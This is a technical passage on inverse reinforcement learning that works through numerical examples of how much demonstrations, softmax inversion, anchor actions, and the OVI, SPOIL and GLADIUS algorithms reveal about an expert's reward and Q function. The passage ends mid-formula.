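*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* compares data sources by the pairs of rewards that they fail to separate. One source is less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair that the other does, and some more. Anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. For example, a policy computed from a Q function is at least as ambiguous as the Q function, because two rewards with the same Q function must also have the same policy.

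The comparison below also explains what each result means for the Q function. It assumes unlimited data covering every state, a known environment, and a known temperature wherever the expert's choices are noisy.

| Data source | Changes in reward that leave the data the same | What stays open in Q |
|---|---|---|
| The Q function itself | Redistribution among possible next states, with the same expected reward | Nothing |
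| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of trajectory | Rewards of impossible transitions | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with one common value at all starting states | Levels, though starting states share one shift |
| Softmax policy | Any potential shaping, and redistribution among next states | One level per state |
| Optimal policy that shows all tied actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Levels, and the size of every non-zero gap |

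The reward determines the Q function, which in turn determines the softmax policy. The policy does not determine the overall level of the Q values in each state, so no algorithm can recover those levels from the policy without further information. Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour can reveal more about the reward, because the pieces may start anywhere and may have different lengths, including zero. Comparing a single step with no step at all shows whether that step's reward is positive, and under the assumed noise the frequency of each answer shows the reward's size.

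A noisy policy is more informative than an optimal one only when the frequency of each mistake depends on how much expected return it loses. An expert who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random makes small and large mistakes equally often. As with an optimal expert, their data show which action is best in each state but not by how much.

### Other distributions of noise

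The logarithms in the inversion come from the Gumbel distribution of the shocks. With two actions, the agent moves when the gap in favour of moving exceeds the difference between the two shocks. If F is the distribution function of that difference, the agent moves with probability p = F(gap), so the gap is F⁻¹(p). Hotz and Miller proved that the map from value differences to choice probabilities can be inverted for any number of actions and for shock distributions with a well-defined density. But the researcher must know the distribution, because different distributions give different inverses.

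The gaps below all come from the same expert, with independent shocks that have the same variance as the standard Gumbel. The last column shows the gap for an action chosen 99.9% of the time.

| Shocks | Gap in A (80%) | Gap in B (90%) | Ratio of B to A | Gap at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1.386 | 2.197 | 1.585 | 6.91 |
| Normal | 1.527 | 2.324 | 1.523 | 5.61 |
| Exponential | 1.175 | 2.064 | 1.756 | 7.97 |

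For moderate frequencies the gaps differ by up to about 30%. For very rare mistakes they differ by more than 2, because they depend on the tails of the distribution, which the choices provide little information about. The state values also change, because log-sum-exp is the expected maximum only for Gumbel shocks. A researcher who assumes normal shocks has to replace it before computing implied rewards.

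Suppose the researcher assumes only that the difference between the shocks is symmetric around zero and has the same distribution in both states. Then the expert's frequencies show that moving is better in A, that staying is better in B, and that the gap is larger in B. Any two positive gaps, with the larger one in B, fit some such distribution.

Magnac and Thesmar also assume that the shocks are independent across periods, given the observed state and action. This excludes lasting differences between experts that the researcher cannot see. Suppose half the experts move out of A 99% of the time and the other half 61%, and both groups visit A equally often. The pooled frequency is 80%, which gives a gap of 1.386, but the two groups have gaps of 4.595 and 0.447, which average 2.521.

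### Experts with systematic errors

Real experts also make errors that don't depend on value in the way the model assumes. Suppose our expert loses concentration in 10% of periods and then picks an action at random, but otherwise follows the softmax rule. To move out of A 80% of the time overall, the expert must do so 83.3% of the time when concentrating, which gives a gap of ln 5 = 1.609. The expert must also stay in B 94.4% of the time when concentrating, which gives a gap of ln 17 = 2.833. If the expert instead loses concentration in 20% of periods, all the departures from B are lapses and the gap in B is infinite.

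A habit can make choice frequencies more misleading. Suppose the expert habitually chooses as if staying were worth 1 more than it is. The gap in A is then 1.386 + 1 = 2.386 and the gap in B is 2.197 − 1 = 1.197, so the worse mistake is now in A. If the habit adds 2.5 instead of 1, leaving B is better than staying by 0.303, although the expert leaves only one time in ten.

A researcher cannot detect any of this from the frequencies alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that any policy giving every action a positive probability is the softmax of some Q function, so the softmax model fits the expert with a strong habit perfectly. A poor fit can appear only after the researcher restricts the reward or brings in other evidence.

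Discounting is another likely source of systematic error. Many behavioural studies find that people discount hyperbolically rather than by a constant factor, so the weight of a reward falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Someone may therefore prefer the larger of two distant rewards but change their mind when the smaller one is close. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of such agents generally contains too little information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

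Researchers who assume the softmax rule may apply it to different Q functions. A common alternative to using the soft Q function, called Boltzmann rationality, applies the rule to the ordinary optimal Q function, so the agent makes mistakes but plans as if it will make none later. The inversion gives gaps of 1.386 and 2.197 under both models, but these are gaps in different Q functions and imply different rewards.

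The difference between ordinary and soft Q values can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose action x gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with one option, while action y gives no reward and leads to a state with ten options. None of these later options gives any reward, and the problem ends after one is taken. The ordinary Q values of x and y are 1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the soft Q value of x is still 1, but that of y is 0.9 ln 10 = 2.07, because the agent gets a bonus for the variety of its next choice. The soft expert therefore takes y about 74% of the time, and a researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that y earns more reward.

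### How much error in the choice model is tolerable

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* determines which errors in the model of the expert are harmless. An error is harmless if the reward inferred with the wrong model is always equivalent to the true reward. Equivalent can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. Potential shaping preserves this ranking.

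The Boltzmann-rational model meets the weak standard for any expert who takes every action with nonzero probability and whose most frequent actions are always the best ones. This includes an expert with lapses but not one with a habit, because the habitual action can be the most frequent without being the best when the true gap is smaller than the habit's effect. Both softmax models meet the strict standard if their only error is a wrong temperature. In the example, lapses change the ratio of the gaps from 1.585 to 1.761, and no choice of temperature can correct that.

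A wrong discount factor does not affect the gaps, but it can badly distort the reward. Suppose the expert discounts at 0.9 and the researcher assumes 0.89. The implied reward is then Q(s,a) − 0.89 E[V(s')], which differs from the correct one by 0.01 E[V(s')]. This error is zero for the log π table. But a method can also return a table with 1,000 subtracted from both values in B, because that table fits the data equally well. Every choice that leads to B then has a reward that is 10 too low. An agent that maximises this reward with the true discount factor stays in A and leaves B, the opposite of what the expert usually does.

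The paper proves that if actions affect where the agent goes next, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe in general. The same holds for errors in the transition law, where the proof uses rewards that may depend on the next state. These are worst cases. As the example shows, they arise because the levels are unrestricted, so a tiny error can multiply a huge number. Bounding the levels would limit the damage.

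Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One result behind such conclusions concerns small changes in the observed policy. If an expert moves out of A 50.1% of the time, the inferred gap is 0.004 in favour of moving, and at 49.9% it is 0.004 in favour of staying. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, ignoring the size of the rewards, so two nearly identical records can lead to rewards that are as far apart as possible. They acknowledge that their proof needs rewards very close to zero, which real experts are unlikely to have.

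For someone who needs the Q function, the error in this case is only 0.008, and choosing the wrong action would lose almost no value. The inversion is much more sensitive when one action is rare. Raising a frequency from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, from 89% to 90% by 0.11, from 98% to 99% by 0.70, and from 99% to 99.9% by 2.31. A handful of slips or recording errors can therefore determine how bad a rarely chosen action appears.

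## Actions the expert never took and states it never visited

The inversion gives an infinite gap for any action that never appears in a visited state, and nothing at all for a state that nobody visited. Real records have many such holes, because good experts make few mistakes and large problems have more states than anyone can visit. What a researcher can still conclude about Q depends on where the data run out:

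| Case | Optimal expert | Softmax expert |
|---|---|---|
| Action the expert rarely chose | Same value as the best action | Gap can be estimated, with a large error |
| Action missing from the data in a visited state | Value no higher than that of the expert's action | Gap has a lower bound but no upper bound |
| Any action in an unvisited state | No restriction | No restriction |

A true softmax expert gives every action some probability, so with unlimited data it would visit every state it can reach. But the data needed can be enormous. The expert makes a mistake with a gap of 20 about once in 485 million visits, and it reaches a state behind three successive 1% mistakes about once in a million attempts. With an optimal expert, the missing actions and states stay missing no matter how much data is collected.

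Outside knowledge can limit the possible value of an unvisited state. Suppose state A has a third action, jump, which leads to a new state C, and an optimal expert never jumps. Then the reward for jumping plus 0.9 V(C) is at most V(A). If V(A) is 9 and we know that jumping gives zero reward, the best action in C has a value of at most 10. We still don't know which action that is, or how much worse the others are.

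The earlier bounds on undemonstrated actions relied on knowing where those actions lead. If staying in A could lead to an unvisited state with a value as low as −10, the range for Q(A,stay) widens from [7.1, 9] to [−10, 9]. If "move" might leave the agent in B, Q(B,move) can be as high as 10, and a mistake that seemed to reduce the return by at least 0.9 may not reduce it at all.

### A hundred visits without a mistake

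Suppose a softmax expert with two actions never takes one of them in 100 independent visits to a state. If the probability of that action is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.0295. The 95% upper bound on the probability is therefore about 3%, and the gap is at least

ln(0.9705/0.0295) ≈ 3.5

temperature units. There is no upper bound. A gap of 10 would produce the same record 99.5% of the time, and a gap of 1,000 practically always.

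More visits raise the lower bound slowly, to 5.8 after 1,000 visits and 8.1 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A single occurrence of the action is more informative, because it gives an upper bound on the gap. One occurrence in 100 visits gives an estimated gap of 4.6, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 8.3.

The zero-count bound has to be weaker when a researcher applies it to many states at once. For the bounds in 50 states to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to hold with 99.9% confidence, which lowers the bound after 100 visits from 3.5 to 2.6.

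### Why nearly deterministic experts are hard to invert

A given error in an action's estimated probability distorts the inferred gaps most when the action is rare, because the slope of log p is 1/p, yet the usual training objective hardly penalises such errors. Classifiers that predict the expert's action usually minimise a loss that exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of log-probability errors weighted by how often each action occurs. Suppose the expert has two actions and takes the worse one 0.01% of the time, but the classifier estimates 0.1%. The divergence is only 0.00067, but the inferred gap is too small by 2.3. If the two actions were equally likely, the same divergence would correspond to an error of 0.07 in the gap.

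*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes this effect in an error bound for a method that first estimates log π and then computes a Q function and a reward from it. The analysis assumes that every action has probability at least p, and the part of the bound due to estimating the policy grows as 1/√p. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, that part becomes ten times larger, and keeping it constant takes about 100 times as many samples. Halving the expert's temperature is enough to cause this fall, because it doubles a gap of 4.6 temperature units to 9.2. The bound does not apply to an optimal expert, for which p is zero.

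The paper notes that practitioners may clip small estimated probabilities to keep the logarithm stable. With two actions, clipping at 0.001 gives every unseen action a log-probability gap of 6.9, and clipping at one in a million gives 13.8. Both values are compatible with 100 visits in which the expert never took the action, so the clipping threshold determines the estimated gap.

### How a neural network fills in missing values

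A neural network returns a Q value for any state and action, including those the data don't cover. In a visited state, the softmax likelihood depends on the Q value of an action the expert never took, because that value appears in the log-sum-exp. The likelihood keeps rising as the value falls, so no finite value fits best, and the reported value depends on when training stops. If the state has two actions, only one of which the expert took, and gradient descent adjusts their Q values directly, the gap between them eventually grows like the logarithm of the training time, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap.

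The likelihood contains no term for an unvisited state, so the network's value there depends on weights fitted to other states, and therefore on its architecture, its initial weights and any regularisation. Suppose the states are positions along a corridor, and the expert's gap in favour of walking right is 1.386 at position 1 and 2.197 at position 2. The expert never visited position 10. A straight line through the two points gives a gap of 8.7 there, a curve that levels off after position 2 gives about 2.2, and one that bends gently downwards can give −5.7, which makes walking left look better. All three fit the data exactly. The choice of unit can change which of these gaps the network predicts, because networks of rectified linear units continue in straight lines far from the data, while networks of tanh units level off.

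More demonstrations from the same expert would make the estimates of the gaps at positions 1 and 2 more precise, but all three curves already pass through those points, so only data from other positions could distinguish them.

Researchers sometimes add assumptions about the actions and states missing from the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues describe a rule that requires a slack of at least δ for every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited, which excludes rewards that would make unseen behaviour competitive. Conservative penalties in offline Q-learning similarly lower the values of unseen actions. Such rules can make an agent safer to deploy, but they assume how bad the unseen actions are. With δ = 0.5, Kim and colleagues' rule would exclude the expert whose true Q(A,stay) is 8.9, only 0.1 below the value of moving.

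### Feasible rewards when some transitions are unknown

Computing the feasible reward set requires the whole transition law. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, adapted the set to a fixed dataset that covers only part of that law. They assume a deterministic expert, a problem of fixed length, and a second dataset from a behavioural policy that takes the expert's actions and perhaps others.

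Lazzati and colleagues first redefine the feasible set of rewards to require only that the expert earns the highest possible return from the starting states, not that it is optimal in every state. The best action in a state the expert never reaches then matters only if going there could earn a higher return. But the new set still can't be learned from partial data, because the return of an untried action depends on where it leads, which is unknown. They therefore bound the set between two others. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition law consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one. They prove that these are the tightest bounds learnable from such data, and that the two sets coincide when the behavioural policy covers every state and action.

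The same construction works in the discounted two-state example. Suppose the only data come from an expert who moves from A to B and stays there, so that the destinations of the other two actions are unknown. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and every other choice gives 0 except for the reward of staying in A, which varies:

| Reward for staying in A | If the action leads to A | If the action leads to B | Status |
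|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worth 8.1, expert optimal | Worth 9, expert tied | In both sets |
| 0.8 | Worth 8.9, expert optimal | Worth 9.8, expert not optimal | Super-feasible only |
| 2 | Beats moving | Beats moving | In neither set |

The middle row illustrates what Lazzati and colleagues call "a bitter lesson". With expert data alone, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state, because an untried action might lead to the same place as the expert's action, and a higher immediate reward would then make it better. This restriction excludes every expert who accepts a worse reward now for a better state later, a trade-off that researchers often want to detect. Lazzati and colleagues note that the restriction brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to plain copying.

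Learning the outcome of even one action the expert never took can lift the restriction. If the behavioural data show that staying in A leads back to A, we can be certain that the reward of 0.8 is feasible. The data can come from a non-expert, since anyone who takes the action reveals where it leads.

For finite samples, their algorithm PIRLO widens the range of possible transition laws to allow for estimation error. It then sorts candidate rewards into those feasible with high probability, those infeasible with high probability, and those that cannot be classified from the data. One observation per state is enough for a deterministic expert, so only the behavioural dataset has to grow with the desired accuracy. *Reward Compatibility* replaces the yes-or-no classification with best-case and worst-case scores under partial coverage. If the score is the return the expert gives up, the reward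 of 0.8 scores 0 in the best case and 0.8 in the worst case for an expert who starts in A.

### Value-based learners that fail with unlimited data

Many people who estimate Q functions only want an agent that performs as well as the expert. This is easier than identifying the expert's Q function, but it can still be impossible when the demonstrations leave out some states. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that starts with a list of candidate Q functions (ordinary, not soft), one of which is the expert's.

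Their strongest negative result concerns learners that turn candidates from the list into a policy of the form

π(a|s) ∝ f( w₁Q₁(s,a) + … + w_K Q_K(s,a) ),

where the learner may choose the candidates Q₁ to Q_K, the weights w and the non-negative function f. Viano and colleagues call these value-induced policies. With an exponential f the formula gives the softmax policies of *IQ-Learn*, and the limits of such policies include the greedy policy that breaks ties evenly. All these policies give two actions the same probability if every candidate gives them the same value.

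The proof uses only three states and two decisions. At the start, action + leads to the end with cost 0, while action − leads to a side state. In the side state, one of two actions has cost 0 and the other has cost 1. The proof compares two versions of the problem that differ only in which of these actions has cost 0. The expert always plays +, so it never enters the side state and its demonstrations are identical in both versions.

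Both starting actions have a Q value of zero, because an expert who entered the side state would pick the free action. Both candidates on the list therefore assign + and − the same value, and any value-induced policy plays each with probability one half. The policy enters the side state half the time, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about which action is free there. Averaged over the two versions, it picks the costly action in that state half the time, so its average loss is 1/4. So in at least one version the expected loss is 1/4 or more, whatever the number of demonstrations.

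The result does not cover every offline learner. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly, would learn to play + from a single demonstration. The value-based learner fails because it discards the expert's choice between two actions that have equal value under the candidates.

Viano and colleagues extend the result to all offline learners by copying the construction many times, with a different starting state for each copy. The starting action that avoids the side state varies between copies, so a learner can't know which action to play in a copy it hasn't seen. With X rare starting states, X/(32ε) expert trajectories are too few to guarantee an expected loss of at most ε, for any ε up to 1/8. For 1,000 rare starting states and a loss of 0.05, 625 trajectories are not enough, even though the list contains only two candidates. Here more data eventually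 help, because the learner can memorise the expert's action in each starting state.

### Querying the expert where the learner goes

The failure disappears if the learner can ask the expert what it would do in the side state. Viano and colleagues build this into an algorithm called OVI, which never observes rewards. It learns one time step at a time:

1. It runs the policy it has learned for the earlier steps, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert for an action in each.
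2. It picks the candidate Q function under which the expert's answers beat its current policy by the most.
3. It raises the probability of actions that this candidate rates highly, multiplying each probability by exp(ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescaling.
4. It repeats the second and third steps many times, averages the resulting policies, and moves on to the next time step.

The method rests on an identity called the performance difference lemma. The expert's return minus the learner's equals the sum, over time steps, of

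E[ Q_E(s, expert's action) − Q_E(s, learner's action) ],

where Q_E is the expert's Q function and the states s come from the learner's own trajectories. The learner does not know Q_E, but it is on the list, so a policy that does well against the worst candidate also does well against Q_E. The queries supply the expert's actions in exactly the states that the formula requires.

In the three-state problem, OVI plays + and − equally often at the start and asks the expert for an action when it reaches the side state. One answer shows which action is free. OVI then matches the expert's return exactly, although it still enters the side state half the time and the expert never does. In 500 repetitions with a randomly chosen version of the problem, OVI's loss fell to zero while an offline value-based method's loss stayed constant.

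To come within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ, OVI needs a number of expert queries of at most the order of

H⁵ Q_max⁴ log(A) log(N/δ) / ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of time steps, Q_max the largest possible total reward, A the number of actions and N the number of candidates. The number of states does not appear. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and reduces the bound to the order of H³ Q_max² log(N/δ)/ε², so that halving ε multiplies it by only 4, but it still needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories of its own.

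Viano and colleagues also tested whether a small network can exploit values when it is too small to copy the expert. The experts were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on four standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, and interactive methods received 10 rounds of expert answers along their own trajectories. With 64 units per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger, an interactive method that copies the expert's answers, did well on all four tasks. Both methods' returns fell as the networks shrank, while OVI had the highest return at every width and still did well with 2 units per layer. These runs used a simplified version of OVI that had a single policy for all time steps and trained on a mixture of expert and learner states, so they test the idea more than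 the exact algorithm in the theorem.

None of these experiments measured whether OVI had recovered the expert's Q function, and OVI doesn't need to recover it to earn a high return. In another test, on a larger version of the three-state problem, OVI's return quickly approached the expert's, but the distance between its trajectory distribution and the expert's did not shrink. DAgger's trajectories became more like the expert's, though its return improved more slowly than OVI's. A good return is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the expert's Q function or behaves like the expert.

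### Offline success under a stronger assumption

An offline value-based learner can succeed if its list contains more than the expert's Q function. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, assume that it contains the Q function of every possible policy, and assume nothing about the expert. Their algorithm, SPOIL, uses the same alternating updates as OVI but only the expert's recorded states and actions. (It was the offline method whose loss stayed constant in the three-state problem, where its assumption fails.)

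The performance difference lemma can also express the difference in return using the learner's Q function instead of the expert's. The states then come from the expert's trajectories, which are in the data. The list has to be much larger, though, because the learner's Q function changes whenever its policy does.

In the three-state problem, the larger list adds the Q function of a learner that would choose the costly action in the side state. Under that Q function, playing − at the start has value −1 and the expert's + is strictly better, so SPOIL learns to play +. It matches the expert's return by avoiding the side state, without learning which action there is free. The Q values in that state remain unidentified.

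When every policy's Q function is a weighted sum of d known features, Moulin and colleagues prove that SPOIL needs on the order of d/((1 − γ)²ε²) recorded state–action pairs, up to logarithmic factors, for an error of ε in return per period. For general lists, the number grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². They tested SPOIL on a random problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features. It performed well with both a simple expert and one whose policy was a three-layer neural network, while behaviour cloning did poorly with the neural-network expert. This test favoured SPOIL because the environment was much simpler than the expert, and Moulin and colleagues expect cloning to do better when the expert is much simpler than the environment.

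Good coverage can replace the larger list. Viano and colleagues show that SPOIL also works when the list is only required to contain the expert's Q function, if the expert is optimal and no policy the learner might output visits any state more than C times as often as the expert does. The amount of data in their bound grows as C⁴, or as C² if the list also contains every average of its candidates. If the expert enters a state 1% of the time and the learner might enter it half the time, C is at least 50 and C⁴ is at least 6.25 million. In the three-state problem, C is infinite. Viano and colleagues do not consider the condition easy to satisfy in practice.

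Expert queries help most in unvisited states when the goal is to recover the Q function itself. One answer from an optimal expert identifies a best action there, and 100 answers from a softmax expert estimate the gaps as precisely as 100 visits would. In a visited state where an action has never appeared, further queries only raise the lower bound on its gap, at the same logarithmic rate as further visits. Queries also don't determine the overall level of each state's Q values or reveal where an unchosen action leads. OVI queries the expert only in states that its own policy reaches, so a researcher using it to recover the Q function has to add queries in other states.

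## Fixing the levels with an action whose reward is known

Because demonstrations and queries don't determine the levels, economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. This anchor action is often doing nothing or leaving, and economists often set its reward to zero. Knowing one reward per state makes the whole Q function unique, but an error in that reward makes the recovered Q function wrong.

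### The anchor theorem

Kang proves Magnac and Thesmar's result for infinite-horizon problems. Suppose we know a softmax expert's choice probabilities in every state, the discount factor and the transition law, and that each state s has an anchor action a_s with a known reward g(s). Then exactly one Q function and one reward function are consistent with this information. The anchor action may differ between states.

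The proof starts from the Hotz–Miller inversion, which gives the gap between the anchor and every other action. Only the anchor's own Q value is missing, and there are two ways to write it. By the softmax rule it is V(s) + log π(a_s|s). By the soft Bellman equation it is g(s) + γ E[V(s')], where s' is the state that follows the anchor. Setting the two equal gives

V(s) = g(s) − log π(a_s|s) + γ E[V(s') | s, a_s].

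The only unknown in this equation is V, and the equation is linear in V because the anchor's observed frequency, π(a_s|s), has replaced the log-sum-exp. It is the value equation of an agent who takes the anchor in every period and receives g(s) − log π(a_s|s) each time. Like the Bellman equation for a known reward, it has exactly one solution. With V known, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) gives every Q value, and the formula for the implied reward gives every reward.

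The term −log π(a_s|s) is what the expert gains from choosing freely in s instead of having to take the anchor. It is close to zero where the expert nearly always takes the anchor and large where the expert rarely does.

To find the Q function, we need to know only where the anchor action leads. We need to know where the other actions lead only to recover their rewards. The expert must take the anchor with positive probability in every state, and the data must cover every state that a run of anchor actions can reach. If the anchor never appears in the data for a state, the estimate of V there depends on the threshold at which we clip the anchor's estimated probability. With γ = 0.9 and an anchor that keeps the agent in the same state, lowering the threshold from one in a thousand to one in a million adds 69 to V.

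The theorem fails for an optimal expert, because the expert's action frequencies don't reveal the gaps between Q values. Suppose the expert always moves in A and always stays in B, and the anchor action is staying, with a reward of zero. Then V(B) = 0, because the expert stays in B forever. In A the expert moves instead of staying, which shows only that V(A) ≥ 0.9 V(A), so V(A) can be any non-negative number.

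### Replacing a bus engine

Kang's example of an anchor is engine replacement in Rust's bus study, where the state is the mileage x. Replacement costs a known amount C and resets the mileage to its starting value, here numbered 1. The anchor equation becomes

V(x) = −C − log π(replace|x) + γ V(1).

The cost and the last term are the same at every mileage, so they cancel when we compare two buses:

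V(x) − V(1) = log π(replace|1) − log π(replace|x)

If the superintendent replaces 1% of engines at mileage 1 and 20% at mileage 5, a bus at mileage 5 is worth 3.0 less than one with a new engine. We can calculate this difference without knowing the price of an engine or the discount factor.

The replacement cost sets the common level. With a discount factor of 0.95, V(1) is −7.9 if replacement costs 5 and 12.1 if it costs 4. These costs are in units of the temperature, so the researcher must first convert a dollar price to those units. An anchor reward of zero needs no conversion, since zero is the same in every unit.

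The comparison between buses relies on replacement costing the same at every mileage. If an old engine fetches 1 less as scrap than a new one, the bus at mileage 5 is worth 4.0 less, not 3.0, but we can't tell this from the replacement frequencies.

The calculation is even shorter when the expert can quit for good. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. Stopping gives zero reward now and later, so its Q value is zero and V(s) = −log π(stop|s). The value of having the choice to continue is therefore 3.0 where 5% of readers stop and 1.6 where 20% stop.

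### Two anchors for the same frequencies

The expert in the earlier example moves out of A 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time, with γ = 0.9. If staying has a reward of zero in both states, the anchor equation in A is V(A) = −ln 0.2 + 0.9 V(A), so V(A) = 1.609/0.1 = 16.09. The same equation in B gives V(B) = 0.105/0.1 = 1.05.

If moving has a reward of zero instead, each state's value depends on the other's:

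V(A) = 0.223 + 0.9 V(B)

V(B) = 2.303 + 0.9 V(A)

The solution is V(A) = 12.08 and V(B) = 13.18. The full Q functions and rewards are:

| Choice | Frequency | Q if staying pays 0 | Implied reward | Q if moving pays 0 | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 20% | 14.48 | 0 | 10.47 | −0.40 |
| Move from A to B | 80% | 15.87 | 14.92 | 11.86 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 13.07 | 1.21 |
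| Move from B to A | 10% | −1.25 | −15.73 | 10.87 | 0 |

Both Q functions reproduce the frequencies exactly, but they rank the states differently. With staying as the anchor, A is better by 15.04, because the agent there can still collect a large one-off reward for leaving. With moving as the anchor, B is better by 1.09, because staying there gives a reward of 1.21 every period. The anchor therefore affects which state someone would choose to start an agent in.

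The difference comes from small errors that accumulate. Suppose moving has zero reward, so the rewards in the last column are correct. Setting the reward of staying to zero is then wrong by 0.40 in A and by 1.21 in B. Because staying leads back to the same state, the error recurs in every future period, and its discounted sum is ten times as large. V(A) is therefore 4.01 too high and V(B) 12.12 too low.

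An error of at most ε in each assumed anchor reward causes an error of at most ε/(1 − γ) in the values. How much of this error affects comparisons between states depends on which states the anchor action leads to. Replacing an engine sends every bus to the same state, so the error of 1 in the scrap value changed the comparison by only 1, even with a discount factor of 0.95.

### Normalization or assumption

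Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction". Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". They warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model still fits behaviour perfectly.

Knowing one reward in each state leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice probabilities. Every softmax policy therefore has a reward that satisfies the anchor assumption, which is Kang's point. So the data can never contradict the assumption, which worries Rawat and Rust.

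Kang is right when the Q function is used for something that doesn't depend on the levels, such as predicting the expert's choices or comparing policies in the environment that produced the data. Similarly, in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) accept an arbitrary anchor with an arbitrary reward when the goal is only to find some reward compatible with the policy.

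Rawat and Rust are right when someone wants to compare states, read the rewards as the expert's preferences, or predict behaviour after the transition law changes. An anchor fixes n numbers. One of them is an arbitrary choice of zero point, since adding the same constant to every reward changes no preference between policies, but the other n − 1 are factual claims about the expert. For example, setting the reward of staying to zero in both A and B means assuming that the expert likes staying in A exactly as much as staying in B. A researcher needs evidence for this, such as a price that doesn't vary or a contract that ends all further payments.

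Knowing one more reward lets a researcher check the anchor. Suppose the researcher sets the reward for staying to zero and also knows that the reward for moving out of A is zero. The calculated reward for that move is 14.92, so the anchor, the choice model or the discount factor must be wrong. Changing the temperature can't resolve the conflict, because it only multiplies the 14.92. If the known reward for the move were $7.46 instead, it would fix the unit by showing that one unit of temperature is worth 50 cents.

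### Known averages

Some problems have no single action with a known reward, but the researcher may know an average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor to a condition of the form

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the weights μ(a|s) add up to one in each state. An ordinary anchor puts all the weight on one action. Averaging the two expressions for the anchor's Q value over actions gives the corresponding equation for V:

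V(s) = g(s) − Σ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ E_μ[V(s')]

E_μ is the expectation when the agent picks actions with probabilities μ. The equation is again linear and has one solution.

With equal weights and g = 0, the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the example, this gives V(A) = 10.46 and V(B) = 10.75, a third pair of values from the same frequencies. Weighting all actions equally is an assumption about the expert too, because it requires the average reward across actions to be the same in every state.

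The condition is most useful when a researcher can measure g. Suppose one hospital dataset records patients' conditions and treatments but no outcomes, while another records conditions and outcomes but no treatments. If doctors followed the same policy in both, the mean outcome for each condition is the average reward under that policy. Setting μ to the doctors' policy π and g to the mean outcome then identifies the Q function, which would not be possible with either dataset alone. This requires that the recorded outcome is what the doctors were trying to improve.

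A researcher may instead know the long-run value h(s) of some reference policy μ, for example from past results of standard care. The average reward under μ is then g(s) = h(s) − γ E_μ[h(s')], and the same equation applies.

The known rewards can also all be in one state. Suppose we know that both actions in A have a reward of zero and know nothing about the rewards in B. Staying in A gives V(A) = 16.09 as before. Moving gives 15.87 = 0 + 0.9 V(B), so V(B) = 17.63. This works because moving leads to B. If both actions led back to A, their rewards would contain no information about B.

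### Estimating the levels from single transitions

In a small problem, a researcher can count the expert's choices and the transitions that follow the anchor action, then solve the linear equations directly. The estimated levels are much noisier than the estimated gaps. After 100 visits to A, the estimated gap at A has a standard error of 0.25, while the estimate of V(A), with staying as the anchor, has a standard error of 2.0.

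Large problems call for a neural network, and with it comes a difficulty known as double sampling. The network should satisfy the anchor equation, so an obvious approach is to minimise the squared difference between Q(s,a_s) and g(s) + γV(s'), using the next state s' in the data. But the equation contains the expected value of V(s'), and the data contain only one draw. Kang shows that the average of the squared difference is

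(error in the equation)² + γ² Var[V(s')].

The variance depends on Q, so the minimisation also reduces the variance by making the values of the possible next states too similar. More data don't correct this. Two independent next states from the same state and action would, because the product of their two errors has the right average, but demonstrations rarely contain such pairs.

The original two-state example has no such variance because its transitions are deterministic. Suppose instead that an agent who tries to stay ends up in A or B with equal probability, with the same choice frequencies, a reward of zero for trying to stay, and equal numbers of anchor observations in the two states. The anchor equation gives V(A) − V(B) = ln 0.9 − ln 0.2 = 1.50. Minimising the squared difference with unlimited data instead gives V(A) − V(B) = 1.50/1.81 = 0.83, which is almost half too small.

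### GLADIUS

Kang and colleagues correct this bias in an algorithm called GLADIUS, which trains two networks. One represents Q. The other, ζ(s,a), predicts V(s') from the current state and action. For each observation, the loss is

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a_s] × { (g(s) + γV(s') − Q(s,a))² − γ² (V(s') − ζ(s,a))² },

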